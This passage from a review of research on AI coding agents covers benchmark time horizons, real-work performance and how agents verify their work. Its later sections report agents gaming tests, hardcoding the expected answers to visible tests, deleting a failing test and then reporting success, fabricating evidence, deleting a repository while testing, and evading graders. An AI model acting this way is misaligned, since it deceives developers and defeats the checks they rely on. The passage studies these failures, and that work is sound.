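The trend is steadier because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change that time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by assigning its stronger people to its harder tasks, a possibility the public data could not rule out.

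Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty at every task length. Reanalysing METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, they replaced the straight line in the formula with a curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at the two ends of that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time.

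Today's horizons are far above the flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But their result means that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability. The relation could bend again in either direction on tasks that take weeks, and they recommend checking for this as benchmarks add longer tasks.

### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, who writes a technology newsletter, thinks benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. Naam puts the best model's 80% horizon on benchmarks at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

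Naam extrapolated the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure it. Comparing the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, rather than for the best model available, reduces the ratios only to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could finish, an objection that Naam discusses. METR checks that its tasks are feasible, but an employee may ask for something that needs a password the agent doesn't have, or for a fix to a bug in another company's software. Even a modest share of such requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that 19% of the requests to the imaginary agent are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it has to succeed on 99% of the possible ones. It can do that only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, so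 its 80% horizon falls to that length from 8 hours, even though its ability hasn't changed.

Impossible requests can't explain everything, though, because that agent would still complete about 73% of all three-hour requests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI data, reports a success rate of only 46% in October, up from 23% in March, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents were improving quickly on real work too, but from a much lower level than METR's tasks would suggest.

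METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for employees.

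### Rebuilding whole programs

Agents can nevertheless complete some projects far longer than a working week. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent works without internet access, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests. The agent never sees some of these tests, so a program that only stored the answers to the visible ones would fail.

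Epoch AI also gives agents a budget that matches the size of the task. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks, so an agent may fail only because it ran out of money. One run on one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only a rare case in a little-used command that edits dates. That is not a complete solution under the benchmark's strict rule, but Epoch AI reasonably calls it near-perfect.

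At 40 hours a week, gotree is a task of 80 to 680 hours, well beyond the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, which came out five months after Opus 4.7. The two results don't conflict, because a horizon describes an average over many tasks, and some long tasks will be easy for an agent. The agent did nearly as well on hidden tests as on those it could see, so it wasn't merely satisfying the visible tests, as someone who holds the independence view might suspect of such a long run.

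Opus 4.7 may have relied partly on memorized code, since the programs are open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for success, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it contributed. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private.

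Epoch AI says MirrorCode "is not fully solved". Its current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each rebuilt in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Agents get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The original paper used all 25 programs and allowed only a tenth as many tokens on all but the largest, so higher scores on the leaderboard than in the paper would not by themselves show that models had improved.

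Agents did less well on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 long software projects, where the best score in June 2026 was 26%. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have come out since, so that score may no longer reflect what agents can do.

### Changes fit for a real codebase

Most professional programming involves changing existing software that other people will continue to change. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark tests this by judging an agent's change against criteria from the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that violates one fails even if it meets all the others. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on the benchmark.

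Real-SWE draws its tasks from companies' private code, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 38.8% on it. Models are unlikely to have trained on this code, so memorization is much less of a concern than it is with MirrorCode. Agents also lose a real advantage they have on popular open-source projects, whose conventions they may already know.

These percentages can't be ranked against one another, because benchmark makers choose how hard their tasks are and usually leave out the ones that every model solves. Scores of 45.5% on FrontierCode and 26% on SWE-Marathon don't mean that agents are better at production changes than at large projects, particularly as the scores belong to different models from different months. The benchmarks do show that strong models still fail on many changes much smaller than gotree, for reasons that have more to do with the kind of task than with its length.

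The biggest difference is how much the agent has to guess. In a MirrorCode task, the right behaviour is always whatever the original program does, even in a case such as an empty file. A request to let customers export their invoices leaves many questions open, such as whether to include cancelled invoices and which currency to use for a customer who has paid in two. An employee would know the answers, or would know whom to ask. An agent that guesses wrong can deliver the wrong feature even if its code is clean and thoroughly tested.

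A rebuild also lets the agent organise the code however it likes, because only the output is graded. It could put all of gotree in a single file and lose no marks. In a company's codebase, the invoice export has to fit in with the code already there. The maintainers might reject it for duplicating an existing function for writing spreadsheets, or for querying the database directly when everything else goes through a shared layer. The export would still pass a test of its output, because the customer would see the same file.

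Agents also get faster feedback on wrong output than on ignored conventions. When a rebuilt command prints the wrong number, a comparison with the expected output exposes the error within seconds, and the agent can try again hundreds of times. This makes a 14-hour run possible, because the agent can find and fix most of its mistakes along the way. The test suite doesn't detect ignored conventions, so the first sign of one may be a reviewer's comment the next day, after the agent has finished. Models also get less practice at following conventions if reinforcement learning mostly rewards what a program can check.

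Measuring a task by how long it takes a person misses some of these difficulties. The invoice export might take two hours for a maintainer who has known the code for years, but two days for a new hire, who would spend most of that time reading code and asking questions. Like the new hire, the agent doesn't know the code, but it often gets only the two-line description a maintainer would get. A team that looks up "two hours" on METR's curve will expect too much of the agent.

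The intent view predicted much of this, although part of the evidence comes from Cognition, which holds that view. Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that rewriting a program that already has good tests, the job Shihipar recommended for agents, is valuable work, and that gotree is a strong example. They can also note that the success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

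A rebuild ends when the outputs match, but in production more requests follow, and the agent may have to extend code it wrote. If it built the invoice export by copying the billing code and changing a few lines, the first version may work perfectly. But a change to the tax rules then has to be made in two places, and an agent that finds only one will produce invoices and exports that disagree. To detect this, a benchmark has to give the agent a series of requests on the same code and score the later ones, because the first result looks the same whether the design is good or bad.

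## Whether models check their own work, and what the checks miss

An agent's final report that everything works can be wrong for several reasons. The agent may never have run the program. It may have run a test that doesn't reach the faulty part, or one that contains the same mistake as the code. Or the report may not match what the agent did. These failures need different remedies. Telling an agent to test more helps if it ran no test, but not if its test expects the wrong answer. Better tests also do little to help a developer who reads only a false report of them.

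### How often agents check

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested which format of design document leads to the best code. Six models each built the same small web service from a written design 15 times. The harness logged every command, so the logs also show how often each agent compiled its code and whether it ever ran the program's demo script, which exercises the service as a whole.

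| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo | Compile attempts per trial | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 5.1 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 8.6 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 4.1 | 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 4.7 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.7 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2.1 | 10% |

GPT-5 tried to compile its code about four times per trial, but only 13% of those attempts succeeded. That is roughly one successful compile for every two trials, so GPT-5 probably often finished even though its code still failed to compile.

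Canedo treats the demo rate as a sign of a model's capability. Sonnet 4.6, which always ran the demo, also wrote the highest-rated code, averaging 8.42 out of 10 from a model acting as judge. Among the other models, a higher demo rate did not always mean a higher score. Haiku 4.5 ran the demo more often than GPT-5 but scored lower (6.55 against 7.08), and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never ran it, scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six models are too few to say how closely checking and code quality are related.

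A second study, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives much lower figures. It tested seven models from Chinese developers on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each turn in which an agent edited a file, the study recorded whether the agent ran a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. The agents did so after between 6.2% of editing turns (DeepSeek V4-Pro) and 13.6% (MiniMax-M2.5). Including checks run in the same turn as the edit raises the range only to 7.3–16.5%.

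Canedo's figure reflects whether an agent ran the program at all before handing it over, while Zhang and colleagues' reflects how much unchecked work builds up along the way. An agent that edits files in ten successive turns and then runs the test suite once scores 10% on Zhang and colleagues' measure, and an agent that runs its demo once at the end of every trial scores 100% on Canedo's. A single check at the end may still find a fault, but the agent then has to work out which of the ten edits caused it, and some of the later edits may depend on the bad one.

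In one of the 17 verification designs that Zhang and colleagues compared, the harness reminded the agent after each edit to check its work. Within two turns, agents ran some command after 90–97% of these reminders, but ran one that the researchers' filter recognised as a check after only 58–72%. The lower figures probably leave out some real checks, because the filter may have missed improvised ones.

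Neither study covers the models that most teams now use. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Zhang and colleagues' study includes no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and its newest model is Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026.

Newer models may check their work more. In June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, the software developer Simon Willison described the model opening web browsers to test a layout bug. The extra check suited the bug, because compilers and unit tests rarely catch layout faults. But this is one user's experience, and it doesn't show how often the model runs such checks.

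Agents also write a lot of tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 frontier models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The agents changed more lines than the developers who originally did the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects, tests made up 61% of the extra edits. On a second benchmark, DeepSWE, most of the extra edits were code rather than tests. For current models, what the tests catch may therefore matter more than whether the agent writes any.

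### Tests that never reach the fault

The most detailed evidence comes from engineering software. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested agents on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which estimates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for all of them together. A program with one wrong formula will still run and produce believable numbers, so someone has to check them against something else.

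Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses. The agents could write tests, run their code and revise it before submitting. To measure what this added, the researchers also had each model write the code in a single reply without running anything.

Running and revising the code improved results on 41 of the 102 combinations of model and task in SimpleAgent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and worsened them on 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, going from 33% correct in single replies to 66% in SimpleAgent, so checking and repair removed about half of its failures. The same model reached only 45% in OpenHands, an established open-source harness with more tools. On one OpenHands task, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct answers out of five to none, although it finished and submitted every time. With only five attempts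 at each task, some of the smaller changes will be due to chance.

Of 1,020 runs in the two harnesses, 94 ended without a submission, nearly all because the agent had used up its tokens. Of the 926 submitted programs, 249 (27%) were wrong. SimpleAgent accepts a program only if the agent's most recent command finished without an error, so all 146 wrong submissions in that harness came after a successful command of some kind.

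Hamdi and colleagues then looked at how the agents had checked these 249 programs and sorted the weaknesses into six categories. One submission could fall into several.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
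| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program because a matrix was symmetric and a few similar conditions held |
| Code and expected answer shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Agent adjusted the test or explained the failure away | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
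| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last edit led to a negative total for permanent deformation, which is impossible |
| Test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

At least one of the two most common weaknesses appeared in 88% of the wrong submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's test on a cube ran the right code but missed the fault. When a cube's sides line up with the axes, many of the terms that describe a piece's shape are equal or zero, so an error in them can cancel out. On a skewed shape, the same error affects the result. GLM-5.2's symmetry test detects some mistakes, but a result can be symmetric even when every value in it is wrong.

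A program can match a known answer very precisely on a narrow test and still be wrong. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 compared its program with an exact solution for a simple, uniform stretch, and the two agreed to about one part in a hundred billion. The program still had errors, and when a separate tester running GPT-6 Astra tried other loads and shapes, seven of its 15 tests failed. After a first repair, the tester moved the object's whole boundary sideways by a fixed distance. Every point inside should have moved the same distance, but one didn't, and Fable 5.1 traced the fault to an incorrect derivative.

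In the more ordinary software tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, two agents also checked one requirement and treated the result as if it covered all of them. Kimi K2.7 Code confirmed that a document compiled but missed that it had substituted words it wasn't allowed to use. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had to make a database query faster, confirmed that the new query returned the same results as the old one but missed the speed requirement.

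Other tests covered the right requirement with too few inputs. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern for finding dates in log files and tested it only on lines where the date came after the network address, so the tests didn't reveal that the pattern missed dates that came first. Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Its tests covered valid and invalid transactions but not a subtraction with a negative result. In that case, Python writes a minus sign that the COBOL field leaves out, and the extra character breaks the format of the record.

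Hu removed blocks of code from agents' patches whenever the tests that the agent could see, its own and the project's, did not show that the code was needed. More than half of the removed code was in fact needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. All the patches had solved their tasks before trimming, so the code was correct but the tests were incomplete. A developer who later breaks one of the untested parts will get no warning from those tests.

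The percentages in the finite-element study depend on judgments by AI models. The researchers developed the categories by reading failed runs, but models did the final sorting. Three models agreed fully on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest. The study also leaves out the checks behind the 677 correct submissions. Many of those agents may have tested only a cube and happened to be right, so the 73.1% isn't the probability that a narrow test misses an error.

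### Skill at writing code and skill at testing it

Hamdi and colleagues separately checked whether, among 15 models, those that wrote the best programs also wrote the best tests. The models had to write tests for code they could not see, and a test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected several faulty ones. The models wrote both their programs and their tests in one reply, without running anything.

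| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Fable 5.1 wrote more correct programs than any other model, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs were correct little more than half the time, and it ranked third in testing. The programming and testing scores use different rules, so they can't show that Luna is better at testing than at programming. Models can still be ranked on each task, and the two rankings differ a good deal.

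A test fails this standard if it accepts a faulty program or rejects a correct one. An agent that trusts a test that wrongly rejects its code may change code that was already correct. This could explain some of the cases where models did worse once they could run and revise their code, although the study doesn't establish this.

The repeated attempts also offer evidence of how well agents judge their own work. Hamdi and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts is right and the chance that all three are. An agent that solves a task in three of five attempts scores 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. Of the ten possible sets of three attempts, all include at least one success, because only two attempts failed, but only one set consists entirely of successes.

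Averaged over the 17 tasks, Opus 5 in SimpleAgent scored 96.5% for at least one success and 77.1% for three out of three. It could solve nearly every task, but not reliably. If it could always tell whether its program was right, it would keep revising until the program was correct, and the two figures would be close, at least on tasks where it had tokens to spare. Much of the 19-point gap therefore comes from incorrect programs that Opus 5 judged to be correct. A developer who runs the agent three times has the same problem, because a correct version among the three is useful only if the developer can identify it.

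### Tests that share the author's mistake

In 71 of the 249 wrong submissions, the code and the expected answers contained the same error or untested assumption. Kimi K3's misreading of a material parameter is a real example of the problem Sion and April described with their double-payment case. Testing more inputs would not have exposed the misreading.

The judges found a shared error in 28.5% of the failures. This matters to the dispute between the delegation and independence views because the share is large enough that better testing habits alone won't make an agent's own checks sufficient. In the other 71.5%, the tests were mostly too narrow or too general, and the same agent might have caught the fault with a wider range of cases. Supporters of delegation can reasonably say that instructions such as "test a distorted shape" would fix many of these failures, though the person writing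 them needs to know that distorted shapes are a risk.

Hamdi and colleagues then separated coding from testing. The tester received the specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. It never saw the coder's conversation. The coder got written feedback and the names of failed tests, and only the tester could submit the program. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Fable 5.1 testing it, the chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%.

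Astra and Fable 5.1 had scored 68.8% and 79.4% on that measure when they wrote code in a single reply. This comparison favors the pair, because neither model could run its code in the single-reply condition. The researchers did not test either model as a single agent in SimpleAgent, so some of the gain may come from running and revising code rather than from having a separate tester. They recommend comparing a pair with a single agent on the same budget. The pairs also submitted 16 wrong programs in 170 runs, all with the tester's approval.

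Fable 5.1 was the tester in the better pair, even though it did poorly when it had to write tests without running them. The difference between the pairs, six wrong programs against ten, could easily be chance. Fable 5.1 may also test much better when it can run a program and investigate what it does.

The Anthropic engineer found that agents are lenient towards their own work, which is another reason a separate checker may help. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related bias in AI monitors, which are models that watch for bad behaviour. An agent with this bias would re-examine a teammate's work but trust its own earlier verdict that a job was done. Leniency and shared misreadings need different remedies, because a fresh session of the same model may be stricter but could easily repeat the misreading.

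### What goes missing in a rewrite

The team behind assay, a framework for experiments on agents, tested whether agents trust their own earlier work too much. In the team's own codebase, Oakridge, one pull request was described as moving an application and everything beneath it to a new interface, but a later pull request had to remove old code that the first had left behind. The experiments didn't settle whether agents trust their earlier work too much, but they produced a different finding, which assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes.

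The team took finished refactors of Oakridge code and removed one condition from each, the kind that might reject an expired discount code. They gave agents the altered code and the log of the session in which the refactor had supposedly been written and approved. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the condition.

| What the agent had to verify | Sessions in which it restored the condition |
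|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules | 36 of 36 |
| A rewrite that kept each old condition as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

When an agent only moves code, the log contains the old and new versions side by side, so a missing line is easy to spot. A rewrite may spread one old function over five new ones, leaving no particular place to look for a missing condition. For example, a shop's old code might have ten lines, each rejecting one kind of invalid order. If the new code is a list of rules, the agent can count nine and look for the tenth. If it is a general routine for validating orders, every line may look correct, and the agent has to remember what the old code did and check where each part went.

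Agents found every omission in the rewrite with matching rules, even though the code was new, which supports this explanation. But the assay team says that its sessions do not isolate the cause. The rewrites also differ in length and content, and two of the groups contain fewer than 20 sessions. Still, the contrast between 36 of 36 and 8 of 74 is too large to be chance, and the longest rewrite included sessions from 12 models, so the pattern is not specific to one model.

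Agents did worst when the missing condition was a new fix rather than old behaviour carried over. None of the 23 sessions on the longest rewrite restored the condition. Another 11 sessions used a real refactor that had shipped with an omission, and the agents weren't allowed to edit the files that needed the repair. They could still have reported the problem, but in ten of the 11 sessions they said the work was complete.

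The researchers planted the fault in this experiment, so the agents were not checking their own mistake. That makes the result harder to explain by leniency or a shared misreading, and it is evidence against the idea that a second look by a fresh agent is enough. The agents seem to have lacked a suitable method. Comparing the text of two versions works when code is only moved, but for a rewrite an agent would do better to list what the old program does and test each item on the new one, or to run both versions on the same inputs, as Opus 4.7 could when it rebuilt gotree. Shihipar advises rewriting a program only if it has a good test suite, and a suite that covered the missing condition would have failed at once.

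Large refactors outside Oakridge fail in similar ways. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* describes a benchmark whose refactoring tasks involve about twice as many changed lines as those of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks. The best scores are just under 50%. Most models keep the existing tests passing, but they change a function in one place and miss others that need the same change, leave unused code behind, or break unusual cases while simplifying the main path. The existing tests check that old behaviour survives, but they generally don't check whether the refactor is finished.

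Agents are not much better at noticing unnecessary code they have added. Hu classed a block of code as unneeded if the task's tests still passed without it. About 11% of the code blocks in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, and 89% of those changed what the program did. When Hu asked agents to audit their own changes, they found 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the blocks they flagged were needed. The developers' own patches contained slightly more unneeded code on average, so the weakness is more in the agents' auditing than in their programming.

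### What agents do when a check finds something

Finding a problem is useful only if the agent then fixes it. In 30 of the 249 wrong finite-element submissions, an agent saw a discrepancy and changed the test, or its reading of the result, instead of the code. For example, Kimi K3 started with the correct expected value in its test but then trusted its code instead. Such a change can be an honest mistake, because tests are sometimes wrong and a developer would want the agent to correct those. The agent needs a reason to trust one over the other, such as a line in the specification.

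Agents sometimes point out a problem and then act as if they hadn't noticed it. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), an AI-generated article about two research papers from October, describes a test in which Claude Code worked on a project whose standing instructions no longer matched the code. It pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the outdated instructions. Adding one sentence about which source should take precedence raised the share of cases in which it followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

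An agent can also spoil a good result after testing it. In 15 of the finite-element failures, the agent edited the program after the last test and submitted the untested version. Fourteen of these came from SimpleAgent, which checked that the latest run had succeeded but not that the submitted code was the code it had run. A harness can easily prevent this by testing the exact files the agent submits.

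An agent can break its own work while testing it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to set up a server that publishes a website whenever someone sends it new code. Qwen3.7-Max, which was told to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test and removed the script that triggered publication. It tried to rebuild the setup but failed the task, while a run without the instructions to verify passed. Kimi K2.7 Code tested the same kind of server by publishing sample content, which it didn't remove. These are single runs, but they are a reason to let agents test on a disposable copy, particularly if the real system holds data that nobody can restore.

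### What the final report leaves out

A developer who hasn't watched the run usually learns about it from the agent's closing message. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of 5,851 real sessions, these messages mentioned about one action in eleven, according to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), which is also AI-generated. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 each, so a typical message covered five or six of them.

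A summary has to leave things out, and a developer doesn't need to see all 61 commands. It is more troubling that the reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it. If an agent planned to test a payment feature against the live service and then switched to a simulated one, the developer needs to know about the switch far more than which files the agent opened. Because the study's validation check failed, the researchers conclude only that the reports are thin, not that they are false.

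Agents' reports sometimes contradict what happened. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent had to update integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It couldn't get one test to work and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its report to the user it put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

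At a rate of 2%, a team that runs 50 sessions a day would get about one such report every day, and its tone would be no different from that of the other 49. The sessions come from a public dataset and Transluce's own work and were published in August, so the rate for current models could be higher or lower.

Agents also misdescribe what they are about to do. The other paper in Pipeline Mag's October article tested agents that developers repeatedly asked to refactor code that was already clean. On one set of object-oriented programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said it would make no more changes, the highest figure in the study.

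Agents can fabricate evidence as well as make false claims. Dan Luu, a software engineer, has described an agent that fabricated a reproduction (the steps that make a bug occur) while searching for bugs. Developers normally treat a reproduction as proof that a bug is real, so a fabricated one is more persuasive than an unsupported claim. It is also easier to expose, because anyone can follow the steps and see whether the bug appears.

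Rerunning the agent's tests on the team's own server catches an agent that says the tests pass when they don't. It would not have caught the deleted integration test, because every remaining test could pass. Finding a deleted test requires comparing the list of tests before and after the change, or keeping a set of tests that the agent cannot edit.

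## Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that cannot delete or rewrite the tests can still write a program that passes them but handles little else. Suppose a developer asks for an online shop and supplies one test for discounts, one for refunds and one for payments in foreign currencies. The agent can pass them all by writing three separate pieces of code. A customer who returns a discounted item bought in euros may still get the wrong refund, because no test checked whether the pieces work together.

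An agent can unintentionally produce a bad program that scores well on the tests. It keeps working until the tests pass, so its effort goes into whatever they measure. Sometimes an agent does work out that passing the tests is easier than building the program, and deliberately aims only to pass.

Training can make such shortcuts more common, because reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in rewarded runs. If the reward comes from passing tests, training reinforces shortcuts that pass as well as real solutions.

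### Measuring the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build from scratch. The reference versions ranged from a reader for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test required all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, and the reference version passed both sets of tests.

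Each program's score is Sion and April's evaluation gap, computed here as the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

Here are invented scores for two versions of the online shop, with 50 visible tests and 80 hidden ones:

| Invented program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 48 of 50 (96%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 31 points |
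| Version B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 points |

Version A is the better program, despite the gap between its visible and hidden test scores. Version B has no gap because it fails both sets equally often, so its developer can tell from the visible score how bad it is. The gap measures how much the visible score misleads, so judging a program also requires the hidden score.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and several Chinese models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Most visible scores were close to 100%, while the hidden scores varied widely. In their headline result, the gap between visible and hidden scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Their detailed analysis puts the increase at 27 points. That figure is for the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rather than for a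 typical run. The average gap also grows with code size. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, and on tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100.

Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The number of visible tests barely changes with size. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 on average and those over 25,000 have 54, so the small programs have one test for every 96 lines and the large ones have one for every 844. This thinner testing may explain some of the gap's growth with size. A real team might write more tests for a bigger program, though it would struggle to test every combination of features.

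One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had separate code for each kind of query, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had brought in. Faults like this and mishandled edge cases were far more common than deliberate cheating. The researchers call their measure the "reward hacking gap", which is a little misleading because most of the gap comes from programs that agents built badly without trying to cheat.

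The clearest case of cheating came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned their expected results from a table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones, because it couldn't compile anything. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer program selected versions by visible test score alone, so it kept the lookup table instead of the real compiler.

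Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, found a stronger effect. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured only the small program's speed, but the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks showed a better visible score without any real gain. After 100 steps, 57.8% did.

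The researchers also had the agents review their work for reward hacking whenever the visible score rose. This cut the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics programs but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems. Telling an agent to watch itself for cheating therefore does not reliably prevent it, at least for these models from late 2025.

### Deciding what counts as cheating

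Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, examined the agents' actions, which, unlike measuring a gap between two scores, requires judging what the agents were trying to do. A language model read the record, submitted files and test results of each of 1,300 runs on their 20 long projects, and gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the scoring program or opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or above meant that the agent had submitted work containing a deliberate way around the checks.

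By this standard, agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned a passing score, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. The rates differed enormously between models:

| Model | Runs | Attempted a shortcut | Submitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
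| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Once GPT-5.5 had started on a shortcut, it nearly always submitted it, whereas Opus 4.8 nearly always stopped before submitting. The harness seems to matter too. In an analysis of failures on half the projects, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in a plain research harness and 24% in Codex.

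Shortcuts also used only 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest attempts at the same task needed. Some agents turned to them after deciding that the real task was too big. In one attempt to rebuild Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided this after about 25 steps and started planning how to get past the scoring program instead. In a similar run, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the plan broke the rules and added, "Thankfully, it's automated grading."

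The 13.8% is a lower bound, since the audit can find only shortcuts that leave a trace. The audit found no shortcut that succeeded, but it would have counted a run as an honest pass if the agent had fitted its program to the visible tests without leaving a trace. One AI judge also labeled each run only once, and the researchers expect that rereading the runs could shift the rates by a few points.

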